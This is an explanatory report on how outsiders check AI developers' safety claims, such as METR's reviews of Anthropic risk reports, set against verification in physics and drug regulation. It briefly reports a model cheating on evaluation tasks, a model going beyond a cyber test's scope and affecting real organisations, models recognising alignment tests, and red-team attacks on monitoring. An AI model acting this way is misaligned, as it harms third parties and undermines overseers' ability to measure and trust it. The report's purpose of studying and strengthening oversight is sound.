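In most outside checks so far, someone reads the developer's internal documents, questions its staff and judges whether the evidence supports the published claim. This is much simpler than using an enclave or a cryptographic proof. METR has done this most often, mainly with Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In five reviews over about a year, METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but it grew more critical of the evidence.

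### Five reviews of Anthropic's reports

In October 2025, before its scaling policy required risk reports, Anthropic published one for practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, a critique by its own stress-testing team, samples from earlier alignment tests and interviews with key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was low. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had by then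 fixed its report.

The remaining objections were mostly to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had treated Opus 4's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this was hardly evidence, since a capable model can still be easy to jailbreak. METR also thought Opus 4 might do hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. Anthropic hadn't published results from anything that expensive, so even the developer's tests may have underestimated what the model could do. METR didn't think the extra capability would make Opus 4 dangerous.

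The next review, in March 2026, covered a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of its risk report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again endorses the "very low" rating, but with two major disagreements. METR thought the model could probably recognize many of the alignment tests as artificial, and it knew of some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed. It also found very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, where Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees.

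Anthropic's private answers to METR revealed two problems that readers of its report could not have known about. Anthropic had reported a high score on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological issues and that the true score was probably lower. The mistake had made the model look more dangerous than it was, but it left METR slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. Anthropic also disclosed that it had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded power-seeking, but that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Its staff had looked over the environments the scan missed, and this mostly satisfied METR.

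METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic revised its draft during the review, and METR (2026) expected the public version to change to match.

In May, METR reviewed a different argument, from Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The argument relied on another staff survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI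 might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* repeats that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

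The October 20 review was the lightest, because Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but didn't, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped Anthropic's notice, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from lesser problems. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the alignment training and the safeguards.

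The outside reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in the report was true.

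The fifth review, on November 5, returned to automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy sets that threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress.

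*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its central estimate in private was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

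| Review | Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | METR's view of the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Mostly adequate |
| March 2026 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Yes | Significant weaknesses, none of them decisive |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Yes, because of other evidence | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment in July's models | Yes, as a best guess | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
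| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, with progress not yet doubled | Yes on the risk, but METR doubted the second part | The public wording was less informative than the private estimate |

The reviews covered different models and different dangers, so the table doesn't show a clean trend. But the easiest argument for safety in 2025 was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that argument gets weaker with every release. METR still relied on it in October 2026. Once it fails, Anthropic will have to rely on its alignment tests and monitoring, which METR found much less convincing.

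### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's doubts about the threshold came out of a much larger project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. According to Brinsa, METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models. The assessment took about half a person-year of work, which a small nonprofit can afford if the developer gives it access.

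METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

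Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Estimates this uncertain can't show whether the true figure is above or below two, so Anthropic's public statement in August was more definite than the evidence allowed. The difference matters because version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy used a similar doubling to help decide which risk reports need outside review.

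In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She took no part in METR's assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Anthropic moved closer to her view that week, stating in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra also compares METR's estimate with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the boost from internal models at about 12 times. She explains the apparent mismatch with a mere doubling of progress by pointing out that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the boost to labor has to be the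 square of that speedup, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. That makes the staff's figure plausible, but the calculation depends on a very simple model of research, and METR had already explained in May why surveys like this are hard to trust.

Anthropic redacted evidence that included METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI. Cotra still calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress.

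### Two scores for o3

The best-known conflict between a developer's result and an outsider's came in 2025, over a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that its o3 model solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the model and found that it solved about 10%.

Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large on this many questions, but the two tests differed in other ways. OpenAI's higher score came from a setup that used a great deal of computing on each question. Its announcement had also shown a lower score, close to Epoch's, for a setup that used less. OpenAI tested the model on an early version of the question set with 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one with 290. The o3 that OpenAI released also differed slightly from the one it had announced, because the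 company had since tuned it for speed and everyday use.

The change of questions probably can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained the smaller one, the model would have scored 15.5% on it even if it had failed every new problem. The rest of the gap would then have to come from the computing power, the scaffold or the model itself.

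Neither company published a false score, but anyone who read the 25% as a description of the product would have been badly wrong, and it took an outsider with access to the released model to show this. FrontierMath is no longer hard for the best systems, which had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The same confusion could still arise with a safety result if a developer tests one version of a model with a small budget and then releases another. An outsider might then find a higher score, and the difference would matter much more than it did for a math score.

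### METR's evaluations before release

METR also evaluates models shortly before developers release them, but most of these evaluations don't produce a comparison like the one for o3, because METR uses the developer's results as part of its own evidence.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A little additional information from Anthropic supported the view that the model was roughly on trend.

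METR had similar trouble evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. The model cheated, so METR could not reliably measure its time horizon and had to depend partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores.

By September, METR relied even more on the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own over 10 business days, including an open-ended research project and a contest to train a small language model quickly. It had access to the model's visible reasoning. METR drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Three weeks later METR published another summary, for Claude Opus 5.5, its fourth such evaluation in fifteen weeks.

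METR's approach is a sensible way for a small team to reach a judgment quickly, but it does little to check Anthropic's numbers. If Anthropic had made an honest mistake in one of the 212 scores, METR would probably have noticed only if the score looked out of line with the rest. METR's agreement therefore doesn't give readers of the system card a second measurement.

### Problems the developers had missed

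Outsiders have also found bad behavior and weak safeguards directly. For example, AISI reported an accident in its cyber testing in August 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

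Finding this didn't take a large budget. At a rate of 9 in 43, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one such case. The result also cast doubt on Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents, that they were mainly operational failures. AISI provided internet access intentionally, unlike in those incidents, and the model still overstepped. Anthropic later examined AISI's nine transcripts and published the results in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report from AISI.

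Just preparing for an outside check can expose a mistake. Anthropic found a fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had wanted to disclose the first three quickly, so it had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. If METR hadn't needed the records, the wrong count might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

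Outsiders have also tested the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. In March 2026, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. In October, it published the results of a similar three-week exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered several new weaknesses. One or two people found them in under a month, which is a good reason to pay for more of this testing and to worry about what a capable model might find.

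### Whether companies act on outside findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of how companies respond to outside evaluations. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

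The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments hadn't done much more. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

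Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%. A developer may fix a problem without announcing it, to avoid helping attackers or embarrassing itself, or may fix it in the next model without mentioning who found it. Anthropic fixed many of the faults METR found in its 2025 report before the report became public. But outsiders can't credit a company for fixes it keeps secret, and the evaluator who found a problem may not know whether to test for it again. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently and in ways that others can attribute and verify.

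The study also measures something different from METR's reviews. A company could report its results accurately and still do nothing about them, or respond promptly to outsiders while exaggerating how thorough its own tests were.

### False results and unsupported conclusions

Outsiders have caught few plainly false results, and most of those were small. Anthropic miscounted one survey answer, reported a SHADE-Arena score that was probably too high, and missed an incident in its first search. None of these looks like fraud, and one made the company's model look worse. This is decent but not strong evidence against widespread fabrication by Anthropic, because METR mostly worked from records that Anthropic chose to provide. A reviewer who reads a company's internal report is much more likely to find a bad argument than an invented transcript.

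Much more often, the result was sound but didn't support the conclusion drawn from it. Anthropic's staff may well have answered its survey honestly, but a few people's opinions can't show that a model is unable to automate research. The alignment tests may have recorded the model's behavior correctly, but they gave little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. Rerunning the work would have reproduced these flaws. METR found them by reading and asking questions, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a large agent test.

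Reruns were more useful when the developer's setup differed from what people assumed, as with o3. But someone had to see the internal version of Anthropic's report to learn that the company privately thought it might have passed a factor of two, or that it had withheld examples of weak monitoring. Neither a rerun nor a careful reading of the public report would have shown this.

METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic's risk ratings does not show that the ratings are reliable. METR often agreed for reasons other than Anthropic's, and nobody has yet tested a "low" rating against a model that turned out to be dangerous. Even if the risk had been ten times higher than the ratings implied, a year might still have passed without a catastrophe.

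### Who agreed to be checked

These cases aren't a fair sample of AI developers. Anthropic accounts for most of them because it publishes long risk reports and invites METR to criticize them. The four companies in METR's pilot also chose to take part. Companies that expect to do badly have a reason to stay away, so developers in general may be less reliable than these cases suggest.

Outsiders find more faults when a developer shows them more, so Anthropic's long list of known faults doesn't show that it is less careful than a company that has never let anyone read its internal reports.

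Another limitation is that METR wrote all five reviews, and it has acknowledged the social ties to AI companies that Gyges criticizes. Anthropic could have vetoed at least one of the reviews, and readers couldn't count any review that a company had suppressed. The Belfer Center's sample avoids some of these problems, since academics can test a public model without the developer's permission. But they can't test internal models that way, or see the monitoring that METR found inadequate.

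## How physics and astronomy accept results that no one else can repeat

Physicists can't always repeat each other's work either. There is only one Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, and each pair of black holes merges only once. Physicists still came to accept the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, and they caught two famous mistakes, each in less than a year. Most of the methods they used cost far less than a second collider, so AI evaluators may be able to borrow some of them.

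### Two detectors on one collider

In July 2012 two teams at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, each announced a new particle. It looked like the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted nearly fifty years earlier to help explain why other elementary particles have mass.

The teams depended on the same accelerator, much of the same simulation software and a statistical method they had developed together, so a serious flaw in any of these could have misled both. But each team recorded its own collisions with its own detector. To measure the energy of photons, CMS used about 76,000 crystals of lead tungstate and ATLAS used liquid argon, so a fault in one detector was unlikely to appear in the other. ATLAS's paper, *Observation of a New Particle* (2012), reports a mass of 126.0 GeV for the particle (a proton's is just under 1), and CMS's paper, *Observation of a new boson at a mass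 of 125 GeV* (2012), reports 125.3. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.6, so the two results are consistent.

Both teams used blind analysis, which means deciding how to analyze the data before seeing the result. A team that sees the data first can easily convince itself to choose rules that make a chance bump look bigger. CMS formally approved its selection rules before anyone examined the new data in the region where the particle might appear, and ATLAS froze its two most precise searches before looking at the 2012 data.

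Physicists normally claim a discovery only at five sigma, or five standard deviations above what the background alone should produce. The background would fluctuate that far about once in 3.5 million tries. CMS reached 5.0 sigma and ATLAS 5.9. They had already seen excesses of 3.1 and 2.9 sigma in the 2011 data. The background has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a 3.1 sigma excess at any one mass, but a team that checks 30 separate masses has about a 3% chance of seeing one somewhere.

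AI evaluators could copy the blinding at almost no extra cost. They could develop the scaffold and the grader on practice tasks, freeze both, and then run the model on tasks the team hasn't seen. But blinding and the five-sigma rule mainly guard against false discoveries, and in AI safety the bigger worry is usually wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A developer could freeze a weak scaffold in advance, follow its plan exactly, and truthfully report that the model failed. It would make more sense to freeze only the grading rule and the danger threshold, and let people keep improving the elicitation.

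Using rival teams is harder in AI evaluation, because the developer decides who can use the model and for how long. ATLAS and CMS analyzed almost the same amount of data, 10.6 and 10.4 inverse femtobarns. AISI and Irregular did something roughly equivalent when they separately tested OpenAI's Astra models on different targets, but neither could insist on as much time with the models as OpenAI's own testers had.

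### LIGO's planted signal

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space that briefly stretches and squeezes everything it passes through. LIGO looks for these waves with two detectors about 3,000 km apart, in Washington State and Louisiana, and works with a third detector, Virgo, in Italy. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly.

Trucks, earthquakes and faulty electronics can all shake a detector, so the teams required a signal to appear in at least two detectors at nearly the same time and with a matching shape. To learn how often noise alone would pass this test, they shifted one detector's data in time and searched again. Any match in the shifted data must be a coincidence, because the shift is much longer than a wave would take to travel between the sites. According to *Search for gravitational-wave bursts* (2009), LIGO also blinded its analysis by setting all its selection rules on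 shifted data and simulations before looking at the real data.

The teams also agreed to let about five colleagues try to fool them by nudging the detectors' mirrors to create a false signal in the data. These colleagues could do so without telling anyone else, including most of the top management. In September 2010 a strong signal arrived. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* reports that the analysts estimated noise would produce such an event about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a discovery paper, an independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On March 14, 2011, with about 300 people in the room, someone opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

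The analysts had found the signal but thought it came from two black holes, when their colleagues had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star. The analysts had also placed it in the wrong part of the sky. Both mistakes came from bugs in the software that planted the signal.

An earlier drill exposed a weakness in the search. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the planted signal fell in a period of strong ground vibration at the Louisiana site. A rule for discarding bad data removed that whole period, so the signal was missing from the list of events that had passed every check. The team had planned a second look at discarded events but learned the answer before doing so.

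LIGO scientists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein write in the Nautilus article *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* that the drill reduced bias. Colleagues who badly wanted a discovery had to remember that the signal might be fake, and those who thought the detectors were too weak had to allow that it might be real. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, the team reused its checklist from 2010. It also searched dozens of data channels for signs that someone, perhaps a disgruntled colleague, had planted this signal too, and found none.

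### Measuring what a search would have missed

LIGO also uses simulated signals to set an upper limit on the rate of mergers when a search finds none. The team adds many simulated signals to the data and counts how many the search recovers. This gives the volume of space, *V*, in which the search would have noticed a merger during an observing time *T*. If mergers happen at a rate *R* per unit of volume and time, the search should find *RVT* of them on average, and the chance of finding none is e^(−*RVT*). That chance falls to 10% when *RVT* is 2.3, so the team can say with 90% confidence that *R* is below 2.3/(*VT*). The 3/*n* limit for clean AI runs comes from the same reasoning at 95% confidence.

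*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reported that the 2009–2010 run detected no mergers and that the upper limits on the merger rate were still 100 to 1,000 times higher than the rates astronomers expected. Readers could therefore see that finding nothing was hardly evidence against the expected mergers. AI developers seldom give readers a similar comparison when a model fails a test.

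Evaluators could get some of the same assurance from a drill like LIGO's. A few people could train some copies of a model to hide a dangerous skill or sabotage certain tasks, mix them with ordinary copies, and ask the evaluation team to find the altered ones. If the team caught all ten planted problems, it could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 74% of problems like those, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The password-locked models that Le and colleagues studied were built in a similar way, but for comparing elicitation methods rather than surprising a developer's staff. An outside body could run such a drill without repeating the developer's large test, and would need only some extra model training and the evaluators' time.

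This is probably the most useful idea AI evaluators could take from physics, though it would work less well for them. LIGO's physicists can use Einstein's theory to calculate the shape of a real signal. Nobody can calculate how a model that became deceptive on its own would behave, and it might be much harder to catch than one that somebody made deceptive for a drill. A model may also recognize a test and change its behavior, which a black hole can't do.

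### The dispute over LIGO's noise

LIGO announced its first real detection in February 2016 and published the data recorded around it. *Data release for event GW150914*, by the LIGO Scientific Collaboration and Virgo Collaboration, estimates that noise would produce such an event less than once in 203,000 years, a significance of 5.1 sigma.

The next year a group in Copenhagen used the public data to challenge the result. The signal had reached the second detector 6.9 milliseconds after the first. If LIGO had understood the signal correctly, subtracting it from both records should have left noise that was unrelated between the two detectors. But Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues (2017), in *On the time lags of the LIGO signals*, found that the leftover noise was most strongly correlated at nearly the same delay, about 7 milliseconds. This suggested that something other than a gravitational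 wave might have affected both detectors.

In *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914*, Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues (2018) repeated the Copenhagen group's calculation and got the same correlation. The group had used the leftover noise from a figure in LIGO's discovery paper. To make that figure, someone at LIGO had matched a theoretical wave to the data by eye, as an illustration, and subtracting this rough match left some of the real signal behind. When Nielsen and colleagues subtracted the best-fitting wave instead, the size of the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.37. Pure noise would produce a correlation at least that large about 40% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the original.

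Two physicists with no direct ties to LIGO, Martin Green and John Moffat, found faults in the Copenhagen group's method. The group had kept a short piece of the Louisiana data fixed and shifted the Washington data against it. When Green and Moffat fixed the Washington data and shifted the Louisiana data instead, the correlation at 7 milliseconds disappeared, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Studies Rescue Gravitational-Wave Signal From the Noise*.

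LIGO and Virgo later published *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019), which acknowledges that the subtraction in the figure was imperfect and finds no significant correlation after a proper subtraction. The critics still disagreed. Andrew Jackson, who led the Copenhagen group, called Green and Moffat's paper "absolute rubbish", and *Noise residuals for GW150914 using maximum likelihood and numerical relativity templates* (2019) still reports a delay of about 7 milliseconds. But nobody else had to take either side's word for it. Two independent answers had appeared about a year and a half after the challenge, and LIGO's main mistake was not saying clearly that its figure was only an illustration. AI developers could make the same mistake in a system card if they don't say which results their conclusion depends on.

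Public data can leave out the record needed to settle a question. *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, February 2026) describes what at first looked like an overlooked collision of two neutron stars in public LIGO data from June 2007. It turned out to be a planted signal that nobody had recorded on LIGO's public list. LIGO takes planted signals seriously, but it had lost track of this one for more than 18 years. The older software couldn't have found the signal because it needed two detectors, and only one was running at the time. To confirm that the signal was a fake, Fong and colleagues needed a record of the commands sent to the detector's mirrors, which isn't public.

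An AI developer would find it harder to be this open, because a transcript of a successful cyberattack could help criminals and competitors, whereas LIGO's data helps neither. Transcripts are also less useful for checking a result. The Copenhagen group and its critics could try new calculations on the same recording, but someone who doubts a finding that a model lacks an ability usually wants to try a different prompt or scaffold, which requires access to the model.

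### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

On September 23, 2011, the OPERA team reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to travel slightly faster than light. That would contradict Einstein's theory of relativity. The team had timed more than 15,000 neutrinos on the 730 km trip from CERN to its detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, as the physicist Matt Strassler noted on his blog. After months of looking for a mistake, the team asked other physicists to help find one.

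CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* covers the anomaly in dated updates. In November OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN and recorded about 20 neutrinos, which also seemed to arrive early. This ruled out an error in the timing of the pulses, but not one in the clock system at Gran Sasso, which OPERA had used both times.

The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports two faults in that system. An optical cable to the main clock wasn't properly connected. Too little light got through, so the clock reacted about 73 nanoseconds late and the neutrinos looked early. The clock also ran slightly fast, which could make a neutrino look up to 74 nanoseconds late and partly hid the first fault. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds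 early, with an uncertainty of about 11, which is consistent with the speed of light.

OPERA's own staff found the bad connection. They had measured the cable's delay in 2006 and 2007 but did not check it again until December 2011, after the announcement. The team then used old records to work out when the fault began. Some particles from space pass through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector about 160 meters away. The recorded time between the two detections had jumped in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, so the fault had affected all the data behind the claim.

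CERN announced the two suspected faults on February 23, 2012, five months after the original claim. In March a neighboring experiment, ICARUS, reported that seven neutrinos from the same CERN beam had arrived on time according to its own clocks. By June 8 all four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had measured speeds consistent with that of light.

Seven neutrinos were good evidence against a result based on 15,000 because OPERA's large sample had reduced its random error but not the error caused by the cable. An outside AI evaluator with a small budget could likewise expose a broken grader or a badly configured tool with a few runs on its own equipment, provided the fault affects most runs. If it borrowed the developer's scaffold and grader, it could reproduce the fault, as OPERA did in November when it repeated its test without fixing the cable.

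### Dust that looked like the early universe

In March 2014, the BICEP2 team announced that its telescope at the South Pole had measured a faint twisting pattern in the polarization of the oldest light in the universe. Many cosmologists expected gravitational waves from the first moments after the Big Bang to leave such a pattern. Physicists describe the strength of these waves with a number called *r*, which is zero if there are none. The team estimated *r* at about 0.2.

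Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern. Dust stands out more at higher frequencies, so a team can separate it from the ancient light by comparing several frequencies. BICEP2 had observed at only one, 150 GHz. The European satellite Planck had measured the sky at higher frequencies, but its team had not yet published its maps of polarized dust for that region. BICEP2's estimates of the dust were too low.

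The Keck Array, a sister instrument at the South Pole, had observed the same patch of sky as BICEP2 at the same frequency in 2012 and 2013. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) reports that the Keck data confirmed the BICEP2 signal at more than five sigma. This showed that the signal was real, but not where it came from.

The BICEP2 and Planck teams combined their data and published the results less than eleven months after BICEP2's original announcement. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) found strong evidence of dust and no significant evidence of gravitational waves, and put *r* below 0.12 with 95% confidence. BICEP2 could no longer claim to have found the waves, though the analysis didn't prove that there were none.

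AI evaluators are in BICEP2's position when a model behaves well but may have recognized the tests. More tests of the same kind can't settle the question. Records of real use might settle it, but the developer holds them, just as the Planck team held the dust maps. The Planck team had good scientific reasons to cooperate, whereas a developer that already has a reassuring result has much less reason to share data that might contradict it.

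### Why physicists look for each other's mistakes

All these methods depend on people wanting to use them. A physicist who finds an error in a famous result gets a publication and recognition, and a rival team may make the real discovery. CERN partly credited "collaboration between normally competing experiments" for resolving the OPERA affair. It had also announced OPERA's two suspected faults before anyone had confirmed them, even though correcting one of them would have made the neutrinos seem faster still.

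Physicists can be self-interested too. OPERA's scientists had reputations to lose, and Jackson reacted ungraciously to his critics. But no one at OPERA had a product to sell, and the other Gran Sasso experiments could time neutrinos without its permission. An AI developer may lose revenue if an outsider finds a dangerous ability, and it can refuse that outsider access to an unreleased model. Drug and car makers have a similar conflict of interest when they test their own products.

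Physicists also had a strong reason to doubt these claims. Faster-than-light neutrinos would have overturned a century of physics, so experts immediately started looking for the mistake. A report that a new model can't take over a company's network surprises hardly anyone, and the developer, its customers and the public would all like it to be true. Evaluators may therefore have to pay people to look for mistakes in such a result, because it won't excite volunteers the way OPERA's did.

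## How drug and car regulators check tests the manufacturer pays for

In the drug and car industries, the company that wants to sell a product usually pays for the test that decides whether it can. The law gives a public agency ways to check the result without repeating the whole test, so regulators don't depend on volunteers to find mistakes. Both systems have failed badly, and the failures show which checks work.

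### How the FDA checks a trial it doesn't run

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and is acceptably safe. The decisive evidence usually comes from one or two large trials. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in *BMJ Open* in 2020 that the median trial behind drugs approved from 2015 to 2017 cost $48 million, and the figure is probably higher now. The FDA almost never repeats such a trial, but it has several ways to check one.

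The FDA's influence on a company's trial starts with the design. In 2016 a small company called ChemoCentryx proposed a trial to show that avacopan, a drug for a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, was no worse than the usual steroid treatment. According to the FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), the agency replied that it would consider approval only if avacopan did better than steroids at keeping patients in remission for a year. The company therefore knew what counted as success before the trial produced any results.

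US law also requires companies to register most drug trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They generally have to post results within a year of finishing. The company writes a statistical plan in advance and hides which treatment each patient received until staff have corrected the data and locked the database. Physicists used similar blinding in the search for the Higgs boson.

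When the company applies for approval, it hands over data on each patient, and the FDA's own statisticians can rerun the analysis or try a different one. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and compare patients' records with what the company submitted. These checks cost far less than a second trial. The FDA can reject the drug, bar a dishonest doctor from future trials, or withdraw an approval if the application contained an untrue statement that mattered.

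### Nine patients in the Tavneos trial

The avacopan trial went through this process, and the FDA approved the drug in October 2021 under the name Tavneos. More than three years later, the agency learned that the original analysis had failed.

The contractor that managed the data locked the database on November 5, 2019, after signing a checklist confirming it was clean. The first analysis found no statistically significant advantage for avacopan in sustained remission. ChemoCentryx staff who could now see which drug each patient had taken then picked nine patients to have their outcomes judged again. Five of the six avacopan patients on their list were reclassified as being in sustained remission, and none of the three on steroids were. The company locked the database again on November 20, reran the analysis, got a significant result and sent only that result to the FDA.

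Those five patients were about 3% of the avacopan group, since the trial had split 331 people evenly between two treatments. A doctor who rejudged the nine cases without knowing which treatment each patient took could still have produced a biased result, because the people who chose the cases did know. An AI developer could make the same mistake by asking an honest grader to recheck only runs in which the model did something dangerous.

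The FDA's checks were poorly suited to finding this. Its statisticians could rerun the analysis, but only on the altered outcomes. Inspectors visiting the hospitals would probably have found nothing wrong, because nobody had changed the patients' medical records. The change came to light through an expert witness's report, filed in May 2025 in a shareholder lawsuit. The FDA then asked Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, for a full account. Amgen confirmed the main facts within a month.

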